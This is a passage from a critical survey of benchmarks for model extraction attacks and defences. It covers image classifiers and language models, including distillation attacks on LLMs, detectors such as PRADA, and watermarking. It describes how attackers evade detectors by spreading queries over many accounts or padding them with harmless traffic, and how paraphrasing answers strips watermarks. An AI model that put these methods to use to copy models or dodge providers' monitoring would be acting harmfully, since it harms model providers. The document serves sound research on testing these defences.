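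Knowing the target's architecture helped little. Against the same target, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 78.74% fidelity after 1,000 queries on original images, while the smaller ResNet-18 reached 82.50%. After 45,000 queries, the two were almost equal. The researchers suggest choosing an architecture that suits the amount and difficulty of the attacker's data, regardless of the target's architecture.

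They also conclude that more accurate targets are easier to copy. The next table shows substitutes with the same architecture as their targets, trained on 45,000 original images.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity | Correct answers copied | Mistakes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
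| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

Substitutes copy correct answers much more reliably than mistakes, so a target that makes fewer mistakes is easier to copy. This explanation is convincing, but the researchers overstate it when they say that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. A perfect copy of an inaccurate model would still have 100% fidelity. In their own results, a ResNet-34 substitute copied SimpleNet with 91.95% fidelity, slightly above the target's accuracy, and they list an earlier attack with 94.09% fidelity against a target with 93.70% accuracy. The pattern is also based on only three targets, which differ in architecture and pre-training as well as accuracy, and it did not hold when SimpleNet was the substitute, since the most accurate target was then the hardest of the three to copy.

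Their most striking result is the data-free attack that reached 78.51% accuracy with 10,000 queries. They compare it with earlier data-free attacks that also received only labels. One needed 20 million queries, 2,000 times as many, to reach about the same accuracy (78.72%). Two others reached 84.51% and 87.93%, but used 8 million queries each.

Part of this saving comes from resources the attacker already had, namely Stable Diffusion, which generated the images, and a substitute model pre-trained on ImageNet. The 24-cell grid records neither advantage, so it can't distinguish a more efficient attack from a better starting point.

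## Existing test platforms for stealing classifiers

Several research groups have built platforms that run extraction attacks under common conditions. ML-Doctor, PINCH and SecurityNet each run one query attack against many targets. This shows which targets the attack copies well, but it can't be used to rank attacks. MeBench compares four attacks on commercial services. CerberusAI tests whether a provider can detect an attack that comes from many accounts.

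### ML-Doctor and PINCH

In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested extraction alongside three attacks that reveal information about a model's training data. They trained 20 target models, one for each combination of five architectures and four image datasets. The attacker knew the target's architecture and saw its output probabilities. The stolen copy's fidelity to a ResNet-18 target was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 52.4% on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

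They attribute this gap to the complexity of the images, but the two attackers also had very different amounts of data. They split each dataset into four equal parts, which left the attacker about 17,500 images on Fashion-MNIST and 3,250 on STL10. The STL10 target was also trained on only 3,250 images and classified only 52.4% of the test images correctly. Image complexity is therefore only one possible cause of the gap.

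*PINCH* (Hackett, Trawicki et al., 2022) covered more architectures, with 92 target models based on 21 of them. Its query attack, Knockoff Nets, sends randomly chosen images to the target and trains a substitute on the answers. Two other attacks infer the target's architecture from traces it leaves in the processor, without using its answers. Knockoff Nets' best fidelity was 95% on MNIST after 10,000 queries, 52% on CIFAR-100 after 50,000, and 29% on part of ImageNet after 80,000.

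Newer architectures seemed harder to copy, and fidelity for a vision transformer never exceeded 18%. Hackett and colleagues suggest that a complex architecture may itself hinder an attacker. However, their attack always trains a substitute from scratch with the target's architecture. An architecture that needs a lot of training data will therefore look resistant, although a real attacker could choose a smaller or pre-trained substitute.

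### MeBench and commercial services

Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, built MeBench to find out whether results from laboratory models also hold for commercial services. They attacked services from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that recognise emotions in photographs of faces, and services from Amazon and Microsoft that judge the sentiment of a text. MeBench has four datasets of faces, two of reviews, 11 substitute models and four attacks:

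- The basic attack sends randomly chosen inputs and trains the substitute on the answers.
- The semi-supervised attack also trains on images for which it has no answers, using MixMatch.
- The active learning attack picks inputs that represent different regions of the substitute's internal features.
- The adversarial attack makes adversarial examples for the substitute and sends those.

According to the paper, the platform has four measures, of which the paper defines three: accuracy, fidelity, and adversarial fidelity (fidelity on adversarial examples). The fourth is probably the number of queries, which the paper elsewhere calls an important metric.

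In most experiments, the attacker could use 80% of a dataset for queries, saw a probability for every class, and was scored on the other 20%. On RAFDB, a set of face images from the internet, the basic attack reached about 64% fidelity against Amazon and 84% against Microsoft. This doesn't show that Amazon protects its model better, because Amazon's service uses eight emotions while the others use seven, and nobody outside the companies knows how the underlying models differ.

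Fidelity also depended heavily on the test images. A copy of Amazon's model made with KDEF, a dataset of posed, exaggerated expressions, matched the service's predictions on 77.8% of other KDEF images but only 33.6% of RAFDB images.

Liang and colleagues list six earlier conclusions that their results contradict at least in part. One is that active learning greatly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. The table shows how much active learning raised or lowered fidelity compared with random queries, in percentage points. The last column comes from a check on a CIFAR-10 model that the researchers trained themselves.

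| Queries | Microsoft, RAFDB | Microsoft, EXPW | Amazon, RAFDB | Own CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.4 | +10.5 |
| 2,048 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −1.0 | +5.4 |
| 4,096 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +3.9 |
| 6,144 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | Not tested |
| 8,192 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +2.9 |

Against the services, active learning lowered fidelity in 11 of 15 comparisons. On the CIFAR-10 model it helped every time, so the earlier conclusion still holds in the kind of setting it came from. MeBench can't show why the results differ, because the services and the CIFAR-10 model differ in their images, their classes and probably their architecture. The smaller gains in the last column are also uncertain, because two of the paper's tables give results for the basic attack on CIFAR-10 that differ by up to 3.1 points for the same number of queries.

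Semi-supervised learning follows a similar pattern. It raised fidelity by about one percentage point against Microsoft and six against Amazon, and from 49.5% to 79.2% on the CIFAR-10 model with 1,024 queries.

Liang and colleagues most firmly reject the conclusion that adversarial examples make better queries. Against Amazon, these queries helped on one dataset and had mixed effects on another. Against Face++, they usually made the substitute worse. According to the paper, they consistently improved adversarial fidelity, but its table shows a decline in 7 of 24 comparisons. Some of the Face++ figures also look doubtful. On one dataset, a substitute trained on 1,024 random queries reached 72.6% fidelity, while the one trained on all the available images reached 64.3%.

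Earlier papers had also concluded that a provider can protect a model by perturbing the confidence scores it returns. Liang and colleagues call this insufficient, but the only change they tested was rounding. They divided the range of scores into intervals and replaced each score with the midpoint of its interval, so anything from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6. Google's service similarly reports likelihood in five steps, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

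Rounding lowered fidelity by an average of 1.7 points against Amazon and 0.25 points against Face++, where fidelity rose slightly on two of the four datasets. This is good evidence that rounding is a weak defence, but we can infer little from it about the defences in the earlier papers, which choose the false scores to mislead the substitute's training.

Earlier work had found that attackers gain a lot by giving the substitute the same architecture as the target. In MeBench, most substitute architectures performed about equally well on faces. This may not contradict the earlier finding, because the services keep their architectures secret and Liang and colleagues couldn't tell whether any substitute matched. Pre-training mattered far more for text, raising one substitute's fidelity to Amazon's sentiment service from 36.4% to 84.5%.

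Liang and colleagues used an archive of about 1.76 million queries to commercial services, made between 2020 and 2022, to look for changes over time. The fidelity of models extracted from Microsoft's emotion service rose by 5.9 points on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. The service's own accuracy rose by 3.0 points, so Microsoft had probably updated the model. The archive stores only the highest score for each answer, so the researchers estimated the other scores by dividing the remainder equally. They found no clear sign that any provider had added defences against extraction.

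Microsoft has since closed its emotion service, so nobody can repeat those attacks. MeBench's figures for the other companies' services date from 2023 or earlier and may not apply to the models those companies run now.

### SecurityNet and the choice of targets

Public models avoid this problem because researchers can download them and attack the same copy years later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 image classifiers trained on 42 datasets in *SecurityNet*. They call 245 of these "security models" because the models come from papers on machine learning security, mostly on adversarial examples. The other 665 are "benchmark models", which their developers generally trained to maximize accuracy.

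Zhang and colleagues argue that security researchers often attack models that perform worse than the ones people use. In well-known papers on extraction and membership inference (guessing whether an image was in the training data), the target models averaged 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while SecurityNet's benchmark models averaged 78.5%.

For extraction, they ran the same basic attack on 389 benchmark models. The attacker had half of the target's training images, saw all of the target's output probabilities for them, and trained a ResNet-18 copy on this data. The second column of the table gives the copies' average accuracy as a share of the targets' average accuracy. The third gives the correlation between a target's accuracy and its copy's. The last column shows how much of their accuracy the copies lost, on average, when the attacker used a subset of ImageNet instead of the original images.

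| Target's dataset | Copy's accuracy relative to target's | Correlation with target's accuracy | Relative loss with ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.3% | −0.60 | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | −0.69 | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Not stated | −0.87 | 41.7% |
| ImageNet | 49.6% | −0.84 | Not applicable |

The ImageNet targets averaged 73.1% accuracy and their copies 36.3%. The copy of a RegNetY-320, a large network with about 145 million weights, reached only 25.6%. The negative correlations mean that more accurate targets tended to give less accurate copies. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber had concluded the opposite in *Attackers Can Do Better*, but from only three targets.

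The choice of targets can reverse the correlation between target quality and copy quality, as happened with SecurityNet's security models. Those trained on CIFAR-10 fall into a more accurate group and a less accurate one. The correlation was −0.36 in the more accurate group, the same direction as for the benchmark models, but +0.998 in the less accurate group.

A limit on the attack's performance could explain the positive correlation. Suppose the attack can't produce a CIFAR-10 substitute with more than 77% accuracy. A faithful copy of a 65% accurate target repeats its mistakes and is also about 65% accurate, and a copy of a 70% accurate target reaches about 70%. But if the target is 95% accurate, the copy reaches only 77%. Consistent with this, many of the weaker models had high-fidelity copies whose accuracy varied widely. However, the limit would only flatten the relationship for strong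 targets, so it doesn't explain why the correlation becomes negative.

Zhang and colleagues think the weaker models behave differently because their developers didn't train them well enough, but that may be only part of the reason. Many of the security models have probably had adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy even when developers do it well. Adversarial training also lowers a model's confidence, which changes the probabilities an attacker learns from. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare poorly trained ordinary models with well-trained robust ones.

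The attack in SecurityNet is also weak. Its copies of CIFAR-10 benchmark models were about 74% to 79% accurate, while Shafran and colleagues' substitute model reached 92.09% with the same share of the training images. An extraction result is only a lower bound on how well a model can be copied, so SecurityNet's results can't support the claim that accurate public models are hard to steal.

The same caution applies to the finding that larger substitutes don't help. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a larger network, WRN-50, the copies lost an average of 5.8% of their accuracy on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. They describe only one training procedure, with 30 passes through the data, and mention no separate tuning for the larger network. They criticise other researchers for not tuning their targets, but substitutes need tuning too.

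The other tests also gave different results on public models:

- Membership inference barely worked on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The better attack had an average score of about 0.565, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. Earlier papers had reported much higher scores on targets that fitted their training data too closely.
- Neural Cleanse, a program that looks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), raised an alarm for 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models. Zhang and colleagues examined the supposed triggers and found that all of these alarms were false. Two other detectors raised none, but the test contained no models with known backdoors, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have done just as well.

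SecurityNet's strength is its range of targets, which lets researchers with a new attack check whether a result from two or three models they trained themselves holds more widely. It contains only PyTorch models, and Zhang and colleagues found no public targets from earlier extraction papers, so researchers can't use it to repeat those papers' experiments on the original models.

### CerberusAI and the single-client assumption

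Providers can also try to detect extraction while it is happening. PRADA, a well-known detector, examines the gaps between the queries a client sends and raises an alarm if they don't follow the normal distribution it expects from ordinary use. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, point out that PRADA and similar defences rely on a single-client assumption: they judge each account separately, as if every attack came from one account. If Q_c is the set of queries from client c, M is the detector's measure of suspicious behaviour and τ is a threshold, then:

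the detector raises an alarm for client c if M(Q_c) > τ

An attacker with many accounts can split the queries among them so that each Q_c is too small to look suspicious, even though the combined queries are enough to copy the model.

Schwarzer and colleagues built CerberusAI, a program for testing model-stealing attacks against detectors. A configuration file sets out the whole experiment, including the target, the attack, the detector, the number of clients and the order in which they send queries. The program passes every query through the detector before it reaches the target. Other researchers can reuse the file to repeat an experiment, or edit it to change one, without writing new code.

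The experiments targeted an MNIST classifier with 98.4% accuracy. The attacker sent 2,500 altered images, first from one client and then from 400 clients taking turns. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attack queries that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Attack | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
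|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client | PRADA, each client separately | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients | PRADA, each client separately | Not given | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients | PRADA, all clients together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| 400 clients, 99% harmless queries | PRADA, all clients together | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

The zero in the second row arises because PRADA, in this set-up, doesn't test a client's queries until the client has sent 50, and each of the 400 clients sent only six or seven. The attacker could have stayed below the limit with just 52 accounts. Lowering the limit would help only a little, because a statistical test on a few queries is unreliable.

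Pooling the queries from all clients made the attack detectable again, until the attacker mixed in harmless queries. With attack queries making up 1% of the traffic, a detector that flagged every query would have 1% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 2.0%. PRADA's result is almost the same, so it could hardly distinguish attack queries from harmless ones.

This last attack is less practical than it looks in the table. Hiding 2,500 queries this way takes about 250,000 queries in total, which would multiply the cost by 100 on a service that charges per query. According to the published procedure, the harmless queries also come from the attacker's own accounts. An alarm about one of them counts as a false alarm here, even though the provider would want to block the account.

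The two tricks may also work against each other. The harmless queries bring each of the 400 accounts to about 625 queries, more than enough for PRADA to test each account separately. Schwarzer and colleagues do not report a result for the two tricks combined.

The paper tests one attack and one detector on one easy dataset. It names two other defences with the same weakness, QUEEN and Model-Guardian, but doesn't test them. Spreading queries over many accounts shouldn't change the target's answers, so the stolen model should be as good as one made from a single account, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy or fidelity of the stolen model. Even so, the second row shows that a provider can't rely on a detector that judges each account separately if an attacker can easily open more accounts.

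### Has any platform become a standard?

None of the five seems to have become a common standard, and their developers mostly don't cite one another. Liang and colleagues cite neither ML-Doctor nor PINCH. Zhang and colleagues cite ML-Doctor and compare some of their results with its results, but don't mention PINCH or MeBench. Schwarzer and colleagues cite none of the four earlier platforms. In 2026 they still described the lack of standard evaluation frameworks as a major bottleneck.

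In August 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet addressed how to evaluate model extraction attacks. This overlooks some of the work in MeBench and SecurityNet, which suggests that neither was well known, even among specialists. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026) still described evaluation for language models as fragmented and introduced another benchmark.

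Mindgard, the security firm where two of PINCH's developers work, was still promoting the platform in December 2025. Its page, *PINCH framework* (2025), describes the original experiments and names no outside users. CerberusAI is too new to judge by its uptake.

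## Testing extraction attacks and defences on language models

Researchers can test a copy of an image classifier by checking whether its labels match the target's. Comparing language models is harder because they write free text, and two models can give equally good answers without sharing a sentence. Attackers often see only that text. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because these help attackers.

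An attacker can download a capable open-weight model to use as the substitute and train it further on the target's answers, a process called distillation. The downloaded model may already have been able to answer most of the test questions, so a high score after this training doesn't show that the attacker stole anything.

Copying a skill is also different from copying a style. Suppose the target solves a maths problem with a page of working. A substitute that gives only the correct answer may have the skill without the style. Another might copy the style by writing almost the same page, but get the wrong answer because of one arithmetic error.

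MEA-Bench, the benchmark from *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compares results under these conditions across six attacks, ten defences, and two ways for an attacker to rewrite the target's answers before training on them.

### How MEA-Bench measures a copy

To compare attacks, the MEA-Bench team used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the substitute. The query budget was usually 1,000. Four of the attacks take their queries directly from a shared pool of 100,000 prompts, 80% of them from real chatbot conversations and the rest from public question sets. The other two build their own queries. The team measured each substitute in three ways:

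- Accuracy is the average score on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and school maths, with each test counting equally.
- Fidelity is the similarity between the substitute's answers and the target's on 3,000 open-ended prompts.
- Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

The fidelity measure, BERTScore, matches each word or part of a word in one answer with the most similar one in the other and averages the similarities. Unrelated texts also have some similarity on this scale, so the score is adjusted for their average, b:

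fidelity = (raw similarity − b) / (1 − b)

Identical answers score 1, answers about as similar as unrelated texts score about 0, and less similar answers can score below 0. If b is 0.83, a raw similarity of 0.90 becomes about 0.41. The measure depends heavily on wording, so a correct but very short answer can score poorly against a long one.

The table shows the results for 1,000 queries.

| Attack | How it trains the substitute | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
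|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Teaches it to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | Trains it directly on the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Keeps only the final answer from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Generates follow-up questions and trains it on the full answers | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | Compares the target's answers with several of its own | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
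| GAD | Trains it to fool a second model that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The attacks rank differently on accuracy and fidelity. Model Leeching and SeqKD have almost the same accuracy, but SeqKD's fidelity is far higher. Model Leeching discards the explanation around each answer, so its substitute cannot learn how the target writes. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but only the fourth-highest accuracy.

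The differences between the top three accuracies are too small to mean anything, especially with one result per attack. SODA starts from the finished SeqKD substitute and adjusts it slightly, so the two should score about the same.

### How much of the score comes from stealing

The MEA-Bench paper doesn't report the accuracy or fidelity of either substitute model before extraction, so readers can't tell how much each attack gained. SeqKD added 11 points if the 8B Llama model began at 50%, but almost nothing if it began at 61%, in which case LoRD and GAD made the model worse.

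The results for other query budgets allow a rough estimate. Each cell gives accuracy and fidelity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |

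SeqKD goes through its data once and updates the substitute's weights after every 32 examples. With 100 queries, it makes three or four updates, which can hardly change a model. The 8B model therefore probably had an accuracy near 60.7% and a fidelity near 0.34 before this training. That starting fidelity is plausible, since both models belong to the Llama 3 family.

If this estimate is right, SeqKD's 1,000 queries raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point and did not raise fidelity. Model Leeching made the substitute's style less like the target's. The table of attacks would then mostly show how much each attack damaged a model that already resembled the target.

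Larger query budgets made the results even worse. With 10,000 queries, repetition in the SeqKD substitute's answers rose to 0.46, so it was probably getting stuck in loops. The team didn't tune the training for each budget and always tested the last version of the substitute. A real attacker would notice the loops and change the settings, so these results are weak lower bounds on what an attacker could copy.

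### Four goals for a defence

MEA-Bench sorts defences by what they are meant to achieve, because each goal needs its own test:

- Detecting queries. The provider tries to recognise an attack from the questions alone. The test compares the share of attack traffic that the detector flags with the share of ordinary traffic it flags by mistake.
- Making answers less useful for training. The provider alters its answers so that a model learns less from them. The test compares a substitute trained on altered answers with one trained on the originals.
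- Verifying lineage. The provider puts a set of questions to a suspect model and decides from its answers whether it derives from the target. The test needs real copies and unrelated models.
- Leaving a detectable signal. The provider hides a statistical pattern, or watermark, in its answers, which should pass into any model trained on them. The test compares detector scores for substitutes trained on marked and unmarked answers.

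The team doesn't combine the results into one score. A watermark can work perfectly without lowering the copy's accuracy, but a defence that alters answers to spoil training has failed if the copy's accuracy is unchanged. The results also come in different units, such as detection rates, percentage points and p-values, so any average would depend on arbitrary weights.

For the defence tests, the team switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the substitute. The substitute is a base model, meaning it had not been trained to follow instructions. The query budget was 1,000 throughout.

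### Detecting queries

The team divided each attack's queries into 20 batches of 50 and tested three detectors. MMD compares the overall distribution of a batch with ordinary traffic, and SEAT looks for unusual similarities between queries. The third is PRADA, the detector from the CerberusAI experiments.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
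| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

QEDKS is easy to recognise because it builds almost all its queries from three starting questions, using templates and follow-ups. SeqKD mostly uses prompts that real users wrote, so it is hard to detect from its queries alone.

The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because they rest on only four ordinary batches. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would have a one-in-sixteen chance of flagging none of the four. The test also treats each attack as a single stream of queries, although an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

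### Making answers less useful for training

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes how the target chooses each word, favouring words that should make a substitute worse. It estimates this effect with a small stand-in model. DOGe retrains the target's final layer for a similar purpose, and Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each answer before the provider releases it. The table shows how each defence changed the substitute's accuracy, in percentage points, and its fidelity.

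| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62%, −0.019 | −0.83, −0.025 | −1.07, −0.023 | −0.34, −0.005 |
| QEDKS | 63.34%, 0.142 | −3.51, −0.216 | +0.43, +0.038 | −0.78, −0.052 |
| SODA | 57.68%, 0.043 | +0.58, −0.002 | −0.20, 0.000 | −0.59, −0.006 |

The only large effect is that of ADS on QEDKS. MEA-Bench suggests that the defences' effects differ between attacks because the attacks use the target's answers differently. A simpler explanation is that QEDKS was the only one of the three attacks to copy much. With 1,000 queries, SeqKD makes about 31 updates to the substitute, while QEDKS makes about 125 with a learning rate ten times as high. Even without a defence, the SeqKD substitute's answers were no more like the target's than unrelated text, so a defence had almost no resemblance to remove.

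### Verifying lineage

The lineage test supports this explanation. MEA-Bench uses DuFFin, which measures how often a suspect model chooses the same answer as the target on 508 multiple-choice questions. Here the paper does include the starting model, as one of four controls that are not copies.

| Model | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before extraction | 27.8% |
| Substitute, SeqKD | 25.2% |
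| Substitute, SODA | 25.4% |
| Substitute, QEDKS | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (control) | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (control) | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (control) | 70.5% |

QEDKS raised agreement by almost 19 points, while SeqKD and SODA barely changed it. DuFFin can hardly recognise the SeqKD and SODA copies because they learned so little from the target.

DuFFin gave the copy a higher score than the control in only two of the 12 possible copy-control pairs. Its AUC (the share of pairs it ranks correctly) is therefore 0.167, where guessing would give 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked most like a copy, although it is a control in the benchmark. It comes from the same developer and series as the target. Capable models also tend to agree on multiple-choice questions because they answer correctly, so agreement alone is poor evidence of copying.

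### Leaving a detectable signal

Three of the defences hide a signal in the target's answers. One of them, Radioactivity, gives a p-value, which is the probability that a model never trained on text with the signal would show a pattern at least as strong as the one found. A small p-value should therefore mean that the suspect model trained on the provider's answers.

| Attack | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
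|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

For QEDKS, the substitutes trained on marked and unmarked answers have almost the same very low p-value, so the watermark can't be the cause. A provider who saw only the result for marked answers would think it had overwhelming proof of copying. The substitute trained on unmarked answers is also a copy of the target, so accusing its owner would happen to be correct, but the test could just as easily flag an innocent model. For SODA, the usual threshold of 0.05 gives the wrong result for both substitutes.

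The other two methods found practically nothing. ADFP's scores correspond to p-values of about 0.9 or higher, and GINSEW's signal-to-noise ratios were all below 10⁻¹⁹. The MEA-Bench team says GINSEW separates marked from unmarked answers most clearly for QEDKS, but the SODA substitute trained on unmarked answers scored higher than the QEDKS substitute trained on marked ones.

SeqKD and SODA barely changed the substitute, so a watermark had little chance to pass into it. These results therefore don't show that watermarks generally fail to survive extraction.

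### Rewriting the answers before training

An attacker who suspects a watermark can reword the target's answers and train on the new versions. MEA-Bench tested two ways of doing this with SeqKD and the Llama models. One uses DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and the other translates each answer into French and back. Each cell gives the substitute's accuracy and fidelity.

| Training answers | ADFP | GINSEW | Radioactivity |
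|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 60.29%, 0.325 | 56.31%, 0.376 | 58.05%, 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.67%, 0.140 | 56.17%, 0.167 | 56.05%, 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated | 48.86%, 0.035 | 51.11%, 0.047 | 48.62%, 0.088 |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points and fidelity by about 0.2. Translation lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 11.4 points and fidelity by about 0.3.

Rewriting the marked answers helps the attacker only if the detector could otherwise find the mark. Suppose a detector gives a p-value of 0.001 for a substitute trained on marked answers and 0.5 for one trained on unmarked answers. If rewriting raises the first figure to 0.5, the attacker has evaded detection. If the figure was already 0.3 before rewriting, the provider had too little evidence to show copying, and a further rise doesn't matter.

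MEA-Bench is an example of the second situation. Radioactivity's p-value was 0.309 for marked answers, 0.528 after paraphrasing, 0.797 after translation and 0.901 for unmarked answers. MEA-Bench interprets this as a weakened signal, but a value as low as 0.309 comes up by chance almost a third of the time. ADFP scored zero in every condition, and GINSEW scored lower for marked answers than for unmarked ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewriting defeats a working watermark, though it does measure the drawbacks of rewriting.

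It is also uncertain how much paraphrasing harms the extracted model. The paper reports two accuracies for SeqKD trained on unmarked answers with what appears to be the same set-up, 61.10% in one table and 58.29% in another. Most of the accuracy losses from paraphrasing are no larger than this difference. Paraphrasing also inevitably lowers fidelity somewhat, because it changes the style that the fidelity score measures, though this may not matter to an attacker who only wants the target's skills.

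### DistillGuard and the cost to users

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence and found evidence that it can be almost harmless to an attacker. The study compared nine ways for a provider to alter its answers. The target was Qwen3-14B, and the substitute was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The attacker sent 10,000 prompts once each and trained the substitute on every answer.

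Jiang also measured what each defence costs legitimate users, which MEA-Bench leaves out. The two scores are:

distillation effectiveness = substitute's score with the defence / substitute's score without it

distillation cost = 1 − (target's score with the defence / target's score without it)

A provider wants both to be low. The table shows the most severe version of each defence, and its last column gives the distillation cost in maths.

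| Defence | Substitute, maths | Substitute, coding | Cost to users in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | None |
| Paraphrase every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 7.9% |
| Give wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 23.5% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13.0% |
| Remove the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 83.9% |

Most of the defences hardly affected the substitute, although wrong answers lowered its conversation rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Each maths score has a standard error of about two points because the test has 500 problems, and the coding test has only 164.

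Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a large effect, and only in maths. Jiang concludes that it works by destroying information that users also need, since the target's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. That fall is suspicious because removing the working shouldn't make a correct answer wrong. In the design Jiang describes, the target writes a full solution before the defence deletes everything except the final answer. The defence's code probably deleted or damaged many of the answers too, or the grader couldn't read them. The substitute may therefore have trained on bad answers, and the measured harm to both models could exaggerate the effect of hiding the reasoning.

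Jiang also reports that this substitute did worse in maths than the same model before any training. No sensible attacker would use such a copy, because the starting model was better and free to download. The useful measure of protection is how much the attacker can gain over the starting model, since pushing the substitute's score further below that model's doesn't protect the provider any more.

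### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) does report a starting score for its substitute. The base model Llama-3.2-3B solved 0.76% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Training it on questions and final answers alone raised this to 3.43%, while training on reasoning from three commercial models raised it to between 51.75% and 54.78%. Part of the gain may come from simply learning to write out the steps. The comparison still suggests that hiding the reasoning protects maths skills, as Jiang found, but it also shows that the reasoning text commercial services release, often a summary of the full reasoning, is enough to train on.

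The main experiment tests whether defences still work when the attacker is selective. A passive attacker gives every answer equal weight in training. The adaptive attacker of Allouah and colleagues first estimates the value v of each answer, which is high if training on it should reduce the substitute's errors on a separate set of problems. The weight of answer i in a batch is then:

weight of answer i = exp(η · vᵢ) / the sum of exp(η · vⱼ) over all answers j in the batch

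The setting η controls how selective the attacker is, and η = 0 gives the passive attacker. With η = 0.5, two answers with values of 2 and −2 would get 88% and 12% of the weight.

Besides ADS, the researchers tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE). It mixes the target's word probabilities with those of a weaker model, so the target is less likely to produce text that the weaker model could not produce. The table gives the results on GSM8K, averaged over three runs.

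| Defence | Target's accuracy | Substitute, passive attacker | Substitute, adaptive attacker | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowered the substitute's accuracy by 23 points against the passive attacker but by only 5 against the adaptive one, about as much as it lowered the target's own accuracy. Against the adaptive attacker, ADS also no longer outperformed PoE. Its apparent strength came partly from answers that degenerate into one repeated word, which the adaptive attacker learns to ignore. Libon and colleagues found that simply deleting the repeated passages made the substitute significantly more accurate.

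The adaptive attacker is still limited, because it only reweights answers it already has. Libon and colleagues point out that an attacker with more queries than prompts can also ask again whenever an answer looks damaged, so they count queries and distinct prompts as separate budgets. Testing a substitute straight after distillation can also be misleading. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that milder versions of ADS made almost no difference once the attacker had trained the substitute further.

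All three attacks that MEA-Bench used against ADS keep damaged answers in the training data. The defence's one clear success, against QEDKS, might therefore be smaller if the attacker filtered those answers out before training.

### False claims of ownership

Watermarks and lineage tests can also harm innocent developers if the accuser is dishonest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied this problem for image classifiers. In the schemes they examined, an accuser gives a judge a set of trigger images with unusual labels. The judge runs the suspect model on them and calculates:

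match rate = number of trigger images on which the suspect gives the accuser's label / number of trigger images

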